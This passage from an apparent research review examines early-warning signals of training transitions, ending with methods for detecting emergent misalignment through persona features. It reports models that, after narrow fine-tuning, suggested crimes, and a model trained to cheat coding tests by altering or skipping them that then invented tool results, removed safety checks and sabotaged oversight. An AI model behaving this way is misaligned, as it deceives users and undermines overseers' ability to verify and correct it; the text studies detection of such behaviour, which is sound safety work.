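More centralization didn't always mean better answers. Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of the orchestrator that chose models using only the transition matrix. Its choices had a Gini coefficient of at least 0.80 on GSM8K and MMLU, compared with roughly 0.35 to 0.60 for the full version. The transition-only version worked fairly well on GSM8K but poorly on MMLU and HumanEval, and the full version was more accurate on all three. A developer would therefore need to test the answers to tell whether rising centralization was a sign of progress or trouble.

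### Heavily used models and models that matter

A model can receive a lot of work without having much influence on the orchestrator's decisions. Ghosh and colleagues measured usage by incoming mass and dependence by a gradient, which is how strongly the probability of selecting a model responds to small changes in the numbers that represent its text. If the gradient is large, a slightly different answer from the model could change the routing. The gradient doesn't show whether the answer is good or what would happen if the model were removed. The title of the journal version, *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026), uses "intrinsic" instead of "causal", and "intrinsic" describes a gradient better.

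The rankings of the ten models by usage and by dependence were only loosely related. Across three tasks and five epochs, the rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.65. Only one of the 15 was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. But all 15 were positive, and with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the test may have missed a moderate relationship.

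Removing models gives more direct evidence. At each epoch, the researchers removed either the model with the largest gradient or the most heavily used one. They used the KL divergence to measure how much the routing changed. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Task | Routing change, largest-gradient model removed | Routing change, most-used model removed | p-value (paired t-test) |
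|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.38 | 0.11 | 0.0065 |
| MMLU | 2.37 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.022 |

On GSM8K, removing the orchestrator's most-used model barely changed its routing, while removing the model with the largest gradient changed it considerably. The difference on MMLU was in the same direction but too variable to be convincing. On HumanEval, removing the most-used model had the larger effect, so usage was a better indicator than gradient size of how much the orchestrator depended on a model there.

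Even the two clear results rest on five measurements each, and these are not independent, because each epoch continues from the previous one. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences. It gave p = 0.0625 for both GSM8K and HumanEval, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

Removing the largest-gradient model lowered final accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on MMLU, 3.4 on HumanEval and 2.3 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure implies an accuracy of 73.2% before the removal, which is hard to reconcile with the 94.0% in the accuracy table. On MMLU, the removal changed the transitions between models 5.5 times as much as the choice of first model, while on HumanEval it changed the choice of first model more.

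Usage was also a poor guide to a model's influence in a simpler system that runs three models in a fixed order and stops when one is confident enough. The first model gave the final answer most often, but the decision to stop was most sensitive to a later model's confidence.

The same gap exists inside mixture-of-experts models. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether an expert's average activity predicts how much a model needs it. They measured activity in OLMoE and two other language models with four statistics: how often the router chooses an expert, the average weight it gives that expert when it does, the size of the expert's output, and how much that output varies. For each statistic, they examined 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they removed the active expert with the highest value, then the one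 with the lowest, and compared the effects on loss.

None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. In all 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, the average difference was less than 0.23 standard deviations. The router's weight for the particular token modestly predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer, but not in the other two models.

Redundancy explains much of this. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. This raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average in the five layers they tested from the first ten, and by 0.43 nats in the last layer. Many of the expert choices that router saturation counts in the early and middle layers may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions, whether or not those choices have settled.

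## Statistical warnings computed from loss fluctuations

To monitor an attention head or a router, a developer has to know which part of the network to examine. Ecologists rarely know that much about a lake or a fishery, so they look for warnings in how strongly the system fluctuates and how slowly it recovers from disturbances. Some researchers have applied this idea to neural networks, where the random batch of data at each training step acts as a disturbance.

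### Critical slowing down

Consider a ball near the bottom of a bowl that someone keeps shaking. If x is the ball's distance from the bottom and k is the strength of the force pulling it back, then

dx/dt = −kx + noise

Without noise, the distance falls to 37% of its starting value after a time 1/k. With random shaking of constant strength D, the variance of x settles at D/k. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time rises from 1 to 10 and the variance from D to 10D. The ball's position also changes more slowly, so the correlation between positions one unit of time apart, e^(−k), rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

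Before a gradual transition, the bottom of the bowl flattens and k approaches zero, so the ball wanders further and takes longer to return. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In a neural network, x would be a change in the weights and k the curvature of the loss in that direction.

Most systems have many variables, and often only one combination of them loses its restoring force. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* (Chen, O'Dea and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of variables varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along independent directions. If there are four directions, each with k and D equal to 1, all four eigenvalues are 1 and each direction accounts for 25% of the total variance. If k then falls to 0.1 in one direction, its eigenvalue rises to 10 and it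 accounts for 77% of the total. The researchers found this pattern in simulations of a harvested population, a polluted lake and lake vegetation, each spread over 400 connected cells.

Variance can also rise because the noise gets stronger. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, even though the markets showed no critical slowing down. It also found seven strong rises with no crash afterward. In training, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch could raise the variance of the loss in the same way.

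### Why an abrupt jump may give no warning

A system with two stable states can jump from one to the other while both are still stable. Suppose the ball rolls on a surface with height

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx

When h is zero, the surface has two equally deep valleys. Raising h tilts it to the right, so the right valley becomes the deeper one. The left valley disappears only when h reaches 0.385.

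| Tilt h | Curvature at the bottom of the left valley | Variance there, relative to h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 10.5 |

If the ball stays in the left valley until that valley has almost disappeared, its fluctuations will have grown about tenfold by then. But if the shaking throws it into the right valley when h is 0.1, the variance will have risen by only a fifth, which an observer could easily miss.

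According to *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021), many sudden changes in nature resemble the abrupt kind of transition, while critical slowing down belongs to the gradual kind. The paper tries to connect the two through states that stay stable for a while after a better one becomes available, like the left valley here. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) acknowledges that we may never be able to predict jumps caused purely by noise.

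Both problems could arise in training. The linear network that Ersoy and Wiesner studied needed noise to cross a barrier. The networks in the lookup task stayed at a saddle, so there was no restoring force in the direction of escape that could weaken. The theory developed for lakes is therefore only a rough guide to how a network's loss should fluctuate.

### The covariance of losses on a probe set

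In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) adapted the covariance method to training:

1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the network's loss on each example.
3. Take the most recent records, called a sliding window, and calculate how the losses on each pair of examples vary together.
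4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this covariance matrix and track two numbers:

spectral heat capacity = average of (λᵢ − λ̄)²

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λ̄ is the average eigenvalue, so the spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions in which the losses fluctuate.

Suppose the loss on one example is 2.0, 2.2, 2.0, 2.2 over four records. If the loss on a second example is 3.0, 3.2, 3.0, 3.2, the two rise and fall together, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.02 and 0. If the second is instead 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.2, the two are uncorrelated, and both eigenvalues are 0.01. Each example's average loss and variance are the same in both cases, and only the covariance differs.

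With four examples, the two numbers could look like this:

| Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| 14.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 38.9 | 1.17 |

The first two rows have the same total variance, but in the second nearly all of it lies in one direction. In the third row, every fluctuation is twice as large as in the second. This makes the eigenvalues four times as large and the heat capacity 16 times as large, but doesn't change the participation ratio. A spike in heat capacity alone may therefore simply mean that training has become noisier.

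Hennick and Corlouer expect a new ability to affect many examples at once. They argue that the network starts moving back and forth along a useful new direction before it has moved far enough for the ability to work. During that time, the losses on the affected examples would fluctuate together while their average hardly changed. If so, the method detects a change that has already begun rather than predicting one, though this could still be useful to a developer.

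The method takes little compute because it only requires running the probe set through the network and doing arithmetic on the losses. But like the selector-shuffle gap, both numbers measure behavior, so even if they changed well before accuracy did, that would not show that structure changed first.

### Four transitions with known timing

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. In each case, they already knew when the transition happened and checked when the heat capacity spiked. They found that the heat capacity gave an early signal in all four cases with essentially no tuning. In the deep linear networks, the losses began to fluctuate together as the network turned toward a new direction, before it strengthened that direction.

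It is hard to judge how useful these signals would be because, as Howe points out, Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times or false-alarm rates and do not compare the signal with simpler ones. So we can't tell whether the heat capacity would have given more warning of induction heads than the previous-token score, which had a median lead of 975 steps.

The sliding window makes the timing harder to interpret. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* warns that a sudden transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation, even in data with gradual trends removed. Therefore, only windows that end before the transition can provide an early warning. Suppose a window covers 1,000 steps and a researcher plots each result at the window's midpoint. A jump in the losses at step 5,000 would start to affect the curve at step 4,500. The curve would appear to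 give 500 steps of warning, but the researcher could not have computed that point until the jump occurred.

Ordinary learning can look like a warning too. If the losses on four probe examples all fall steadily by the same amount during a window, they are perfectly correlated. The covariance matrix then has one positive eigenvalue and three zeros, and the participation ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. Subtracting the trend would remove this effect, but it could also remove the early part of a real transition.

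The probe set limits what the method can detect, as Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. To a first approximation, the change in an example's loss is the sum of the changes in each weight direction, each multiplied by how strongly the loss depends on that direction. Suppose the weights fluctuate independently in two directions, each with a variance of 1, and the restoring force in one of them weakens until its variance is 10. If an example's loss depends equally on both directions, its variance rises from 2 to 11. If the loss depends a tenth as strongly on the weakening direction as on the other, its variance rises from 1.01 to 1.10, and if it doesn't depend on the weakening direction at all, its variance doesn't change.

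Rare abilities are especially easy to miss. If a new ability affects one example in 10,000, a random probe set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A developer worried about a particular harmful behavior could write relevant examples by hand, including harmful answers that the model would not yet give. But the developer could also simply track the loss on those answers, so computing the covariance would be worth the extra trouble only if it changed before the loss did.

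### Swapping the order of two batches

Xu measured a different effect of the randomness in training and, unlike Hennick and Corlouer, reported lead times. Xu took a small training step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returned to the starting weights and took the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps taken from the starting weights.

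Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 0, and a step size of 0.1. The loss on batch A is lowest when the weight is 1, the loss on batch B is lowest when it is −1, and both losses have a curvature of 1. Training on A and then B gives a weight of −0.01, while B and then A gives 0.01. These results differ by 0.02 and each first step has a length of 0.1, so the defect is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If the curvatures were ten times as large but the starting gradients were the same, the defect would be 20. If the gradients didn't change with the weight, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero.

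Xu had already used this measure, the defect, to find a rise in curvature before grokking in modular arithmetic. Xu then tried it on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Xu counted the defect as having risen once it was above 20 and more than ten times its starting level. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked.

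For SCAN, Xu fitted the lead with the equation

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The equation gives a lead of about 970 steps for a network that groks at step 1,700, the fastest timescale in the experiment. For the slowest run, which grokked at about step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would place the warning before training began. The equation describes a general trend but cannot be right for slow runs. At slow learning rates, the measured lead was 90% to 97% of the time to grokking, so the defect rose soon after training began, and a developer could not have used it to predict how much longer to wait.

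Only two of the 29 runs failed to grok, too few to estimate how often the defect would rise without grokking. Another signal, the concentration of the weights' movement along one main direction, fell before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic but after grokking on SCAN.

### The feature lottery

*Feature Lottery?* looks for warnings in the activations instead of the losses. It adds a probe that describes the activations as a set of round clusters of equal width. The probe learns alongside the network but doesn't affect it. If β is one divided by the variance of each cluster, the critical value is

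β_c = 1/λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The paper tracks the ratio β/β_c, which equals λ_max divided by the clusters' variance. Below 1, all the cluster centers tend to stay at the average activation. Above 1, that arrangement becomes unstable and the centers start to separate. If λ_max is 4, clusters with a variance of 9 give a ratio of 0.44, and clusters with a variance of 1 give a ratio of 4.

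In the paper's modular-addition experiments, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, while networks with the main settings grokked at about step 8,900. The ratio also passed 1 in three networks trained without weight decay, which did not grok within 50,000 steps and ended with a higher ratio than the networks that did. As a warning of grokking, the crossing would have been a false alarm for all three.

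The paper argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will grok. Nearly all of the predictive power seems to come from the weight decay. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed grokking from step 8,900 to about step 147,000, but the ratio crossed 1 at step 36 or 37 regardless of the weight decay. A developer who knew the weight decay and had results from earlier runs could make much the same prediction without the ratio.

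The "lottery" in the title comes from a separate experiment on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a language model's activations from a few active features, which researchers hope will be easier to interpret. This one had 2,048 features, used 64 at a time, and trained for 20,000 steps on activations from a small Pythia model. The paper measured each feature's purity, meaning how consistently it responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. It then compared purity during training with purity at the end.

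| Step | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

At step 1,000, or 5% of training, a feature's purity already predicted its final purity moderately well. The purest tenth of features at that step had an average purity of 0.82 at the end of training, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth. The paper describes 0.82 as 12 times the result of random selection, which it takes to be 1/15, or 0.067, because there are 15 parts of speech. But features picked at random from the trained autoencoder would have a typical purity of about 0.56, the median for active features. Compared with that baseline, selecting the purest tenth at step 1,000 improves purity by a factor of about 1.5.

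The smaller effect still seems real. It appeared with all three random seeds, in a second type of autoencoder, and in dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features. It also held both among features that respond to rare words and among those that respond to common ones, so it isn't just a result of some features responding to words like "the".

Here, early structure predicted later structure. The language model was frozen, so the experiment can't show when the model's own features settled or whether its behavior changed later. Even in the autoencoder, much of the final ranking was still unsettled at 5% of training. A feature could also keep its high purity while switching from one part of speech to another, because purity measures only how selective a feature is.

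### False alarms when transitions are rare

Even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 windows during training, and 10 of them come just before a real transition. If the signal detects 90% of those 10 and gives a false alarm in 1% of the rest, it will produce 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms will be real.

| False-alarm rate per window | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
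|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Neighboring windows share most of their data, so false alarms would probably cluster, and the developer might have fewer than 100 separate incidents to investigate. But clustering could make a signal look more reliable than it is if researchers test it on only one or two runs.

Testing a signal only on runs with a known transition does not measure its false-alarm rate, and it can make the signal look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrates the second problem with simulated animal populations. Conditions in the simulations never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than others to show rising variance and autocorrelation.

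This happens because a population has to move far from its usual size to collapse, and a strong pull toward that size makes a slow drift unlikely. Populations that collapse usually do so through a quick series of changes in the same direction, which raises both statistics. Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that each was still more likely to recover at the time of the warning. Anyone who acted on such a warning would mostly be reacting to fluctuations that were about to reverse.

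More data about transitions wouldn't solve this problem, and some systems are unsuitable for these methods. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs but never go through a critical transition. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary stretches of neural-network training belong to such a class.

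### What a test on unseen runs would need

Neural networks have a large advantage over lakes because researchers can train many copies under controlled conditions. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with such replicates avoid the selection problem entirely. For the covariance method, researchers would have to choose the probe set, the window length, the alarm threshold and the definition of the transition, then apply them unchanged to new runs. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* also recommends trying a range of window lengths and checking the signal on scrambled data that keep the original statistical properties but lose the order of events.

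The new runs must include some in which the transition cannot happen. Howe shows why with a signal of his own that failed. Like the heat capacity, it came from eigenvalues and needed no labels. In earlier validation, it had preceded grokking by 34,200 steps. But in a confirmation test with rules set in advance, it raised false alarms on new networks that could not generalize. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure, not the approach of grokking.

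Howe's combination of the previous-token head with early behavioral signs gave no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn to copy. This result is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% per run. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such networks with no false alarms.

The signal also has to work when the training procedure changes. In Howe's experiments on grokking in image classifiers, a forecast combining several measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps and few false alarms. The lead disappeared in runs where Howe altered how the weights grew, because this change most affected the measurements that prevented false alarms.

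Even a reliable signal may need recalibration when the learning rate changes. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the previous-token head and the copying ability 2.27 times as long, so a forecast that the ability would appear 975 steps after the head would have failed. Howe found that the number of steps before the head appeared was a fairly constant share, about 84%, of the number before the ability appeared. He then predicted that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the head's step. If the head appeared at step 5,000, the forecast would be steps 5,550 to 6,800. This forecast was correct in all five runs at a learning rate he had not used before.

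Finally, researchers would need to compare the heat capacity with the average loss on the same probe set, looking at lead times as well as correlations. In Howe's 30 networks, the training-loss threshold gave far less warning than the previous-token head but ranked the networks just as accurately; both had a rank correlation of 0.977. Such a test is much harder at the largest scale, because a developer usually trains one model at a time and has no matching copy in which the ability cannot form.

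## Warning signs of harmful dispositions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less time and compute than pretraining, so researchers can easily train the matching models needed to test a warning sign fairly. They fine-tune copies of one model on good and bad versions of the same dataset and check whether a signal changes only with the bad version. Several teams have used this method to study emergent misalignment, which was also one of the four transitions on which Hennick and Corlouer tried their covariance method. The best-known internal signal is a feature that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o. It was unusually active in some fine-tuned models whose test answers showed no misalignment.

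### How narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

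Models fine-tuned on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are harder to find in a dataset. Misalignment also appeared in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when the researchers rewarded it for incorrect answers instead of giving it bad text to copy.

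Wang and colleagues measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and having another model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded as misaligned.

Wang and colleagues use personas to explain how harmful behavior spreads. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. Fine-tuning on bad advice favors any change that makes the model more likely to give that advice, including speaking more like a villain or a cynic. But such a character has other habits too, so the model's answers also get worse on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

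If this is right, the structure behind emergent misalignment forms during pretraining, long before the harmful behavior. Finding this structure would not warn a developer, because models that never become misaligned would have it too. The developer would need to track how strongly the model uses it.

### Finding the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for such a change with a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the feature-lottery experiment. It reconstructs each activation as follows:

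activation ≈ constant + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active on the current token. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the constant is zero, and one feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the activation is (1.6, 1.2), that feature alone explains it, with a strength of 2. If the same prompt produces (2.4, 1.8) after fine-tuning, the feature's strength has risen to 3.

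The search had four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining data. This one had 2.1 million features.
2. Run the 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose. The researchers averaged the rise over nine models fine-tuned on obviously incorrect data.
3. Take the top 1,000 features and artificially strengthen each one in the original GPT-4o, to see which make its answers misaligned.
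4. Keep the ten with the strongest effect, and read the texts that activate them most.

The feature with the largest effect was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text, it responded mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine features had some connection with sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews.

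Those nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a developer who watched only the ten features that rose most would have tracked just one of the ten that mattered.

### What steering shows

Strengthening a feature in this way is called steering. The researchers add a multiple α of the feature's direction to the activation at every token:

steered activation = activation + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense, so Wang and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and the classifier results in *Lagged Coupling* failed this kind of test.

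Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.4% for harmless advice on the same subjects. They compared the harmful and harmless versions so that features which rise with any medical training would cancel out. From the 200 features that rose most in each domain, they picked about 30 candidates per model with suspicious descriptions, such as manipulation or mockery. One in five candidates caused misalignment when strengthened. The feature with the largest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning did. Weakening a feature could also reduce a misaligned model's rate to about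 1%.

Adding any large vector to a model's activations might make it behave badly, so Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool of features that had risen. The table gives the highest misalignment rate each feature reached without too much incoherence, averaged across features.

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
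| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The effect is clearly specific to the selected features, although the low averages show that most of these did little.

Two other results complicate monitoring such features. How much a feature rose did not correlate with how well it steered the model, and most of the 200 features that rose most were unrelated to alignment. The features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 also could not reliably be used to remove it from the fine-tuned versions, so a feature that can produce harmful answers may not be the reason a particular model gives them.

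Harmful fine-tuning may also change more than a single feature. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it damages a model's ability to represent different characters, as well as shifting the model toward a bad one. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% after. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters varied in fewer directions after the same training, especially in the last layers.

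But fine-tuning on secure code also moved GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, more than half of the shift caused by insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, by an average across four models of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. A monitor based on either measure would have to account for how much change harmless fine-tuning causes, or it would raise a false alarm almost every time.

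### A lead in the amount of bad data, not in training time

The toxic persona feature looks like an early warning in an experiment where Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. The table shows the share of bad data at which each change appeared.

| | Subtly wrong health advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature substantially more active | 5% (300 examples) | 5% (300 examples) |
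| Misaligned answers appear | 25% (1,500 examples) | 75% (4,500 examples) |

The feature responded when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The answers changed only when 25% of the data was bad in one case and 75% in the other.

The researchers trained a separate model for each share of bad data and measured it after fine-tuning had finished. The lead is therefore in the amount of bad data, and it can't be converted into training steps. About a fifth of the way through the run with 25% bad health advice, the model has seen 300 bad examples, as many as the finished 5% model, but only 900 good ones, compared with 5,700. The feature may already be active at that point, but the 5% model isn't enough to show that, and misaligned answers might appear just as early. To find out, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout the 25% run and measure both the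 feature and the answers at each one.

The same distinction affects what an alarm at 5% would mean. If the developer adds no more bad data, the finished model never shows misalignment on this test, so the alarm doesn't predict anything the test later detects. The alarm is still a useful warning if the model has a harmful disposition that the 44 questions missed. Otherwise it is a false alarm.

That could easily be so, because a score of 0% doesn't mean that a model never gives harmful answers. Vetter and colleagues collected 240 answers from each model, and a model that gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time would score 0% on about 30% of such tests. The grading also uses a cutoff, while the feature's activity can rise gradually, so part of the gap between 5% and 25% may come from the scoring, as in the exact-match example. The probability that each model assigns to a fixed set of harmful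 answers would be a fairer behavioral measure to compare with the feature, since it can rise long before the model gives such an answer in a test.

Despite these doubts, the result is useful for auditing. A developer who finds that the feature is more active after fine-tuning has good reason to search the dataset for bad examples. Using the feature to pick out those examples is less promising, because training on text that activates a persona feature doesn't necessarily teach the model the persona. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did.

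### A higher reading in a model that scored 0%

Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, using example code that passed its tests by altering them, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions. Its toxic persona feature was still more active than in a version trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

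The model was more likely than the honest version to claim results from tools it didn't have, remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. The internal signal had therefore correctly flagged a model that passed the standard test.

Behavioral tests also detected the problem when they were suited to it. In two of these tests, an o3-mini model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning made more false claims about tools and sabotaged oversight more often as training went on. The feature responded where one particular questionnaire did not, but we can't conclude that it gave an earlier warning than behavior in general.

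The feature also gave little idea of what to look for. When Wang and colleagues strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became more likely to sabotage oversight and invent facts, but not to make false claims about tools. A different feature, which responds to characters lying to each other, did increase those claims. They found it by repeating the whole search with the new tests, which means they already knew what the model was doing wrong.

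### The harm was already known

The study's main limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they knew in advance that fine-tuning on bad data would make the model malicious. They had questions that reliably brought this out and a grader that could easily recognize it. They used the questions to find features whose activation rose, and the grader to choose among those features. A developer looking for an unknown disposition would not have such questions or such a grader.

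The researchers tested how much of the search they could do without this knowledge. When they ranked the features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. Someone who read those 100 feature descriptions carefully might well have noticed them. The next step is finding which features affect harmful behavior, and the researchers don't know how to do that without a test for the behavior.

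The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest changes in the model. Vetter and colleagues cite other work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. The final training of a commercial chat model is longer and broader, so anyone looking for a harmful feature would have to distinguish it from all the features that become more active for good reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training might also change the activations so much that a sparse autoencoder trained beforehand no longer describes them well.

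In the study, the feature's rise perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models. However, the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to help choose which features to examine, so they partly tested the detector on the data used to build it. The result for the cheating model is better evidence because nobody had used that model to choose the feature. A stricter test, like Howe's, would choose the feature and threshold in advance and then apply them to new models.

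### Signals from the weights in a smaller model

Finding the persona feature requires a sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train for a large model. Detecting misalignment from the training updates would be much simpler. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models go through a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, with a matching signal in the weights. Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B with 6,000 questions about personal finance, each with a risky and a safe answer.

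In one study, researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original model frozen. In the simplest version, the adapter changes one weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers, so it can change that matrix's output along only one direction. A sudden rotation of that direction during training could mark when the model becomes misaligned.

To detect turns, the researchers compared three points on the adapter's path, five steps apart. If v(t) is one of the lists at step t, they calculated the cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t). For example, if the list has two numbers and moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the cosine depends on where it moves next.

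| Next position | Path | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | continues straight on | −1 |
| (1, 1) | turns at a right angle | 0 |
| (0, 0) | goes back to where it was | +1 |

A developer could calculate this during training with a delay of only five steps, and without knowing anything about personas.

Rao and colleagues trained the model in three phases, either on risky, safe and then risky answers or on safe, risky and then safe answers. At regular checkpoints, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. In the run that began with risky answers, the cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not match the misalignment scores, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. Gradient size also had an isolated spike at about the same step, which the researchers consider spurious. Gradients were generally smaller on safe answers than on risky ones, but that only shows which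 data the model is learning from, which a developer already knows.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper appears to compare the spike in a run with a single adapter to the misalignment scores of a run with adapters throughout the model. With the original data, the single-adapter model also did not become misaligned again in the third phase, so a good signal should not have appeared there. Stronger evidence is that the adapter's direction kept swinging back and forth in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so an alarm based on these turns would go off constantly.

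These results suggest that a sign of misalignment that worked in one small experiment may fail in a similar one. They aren't evidence against persona features, which Rao and colleagues did not measure.

Rao and colleagues also examined how easily misalignment goes away. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 35 steps of training on secure code almost completely realigned a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues initially found that 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and that the model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky answers again. The short correction seemed to have made the model immune to further misalignment.

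They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky answers could misalign the model again. The trends were similar for medical advice. Much of the apparent change in disposition had therefore depended on answer length. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with GPT-4o, where the data and model were different, but it is easy to check.

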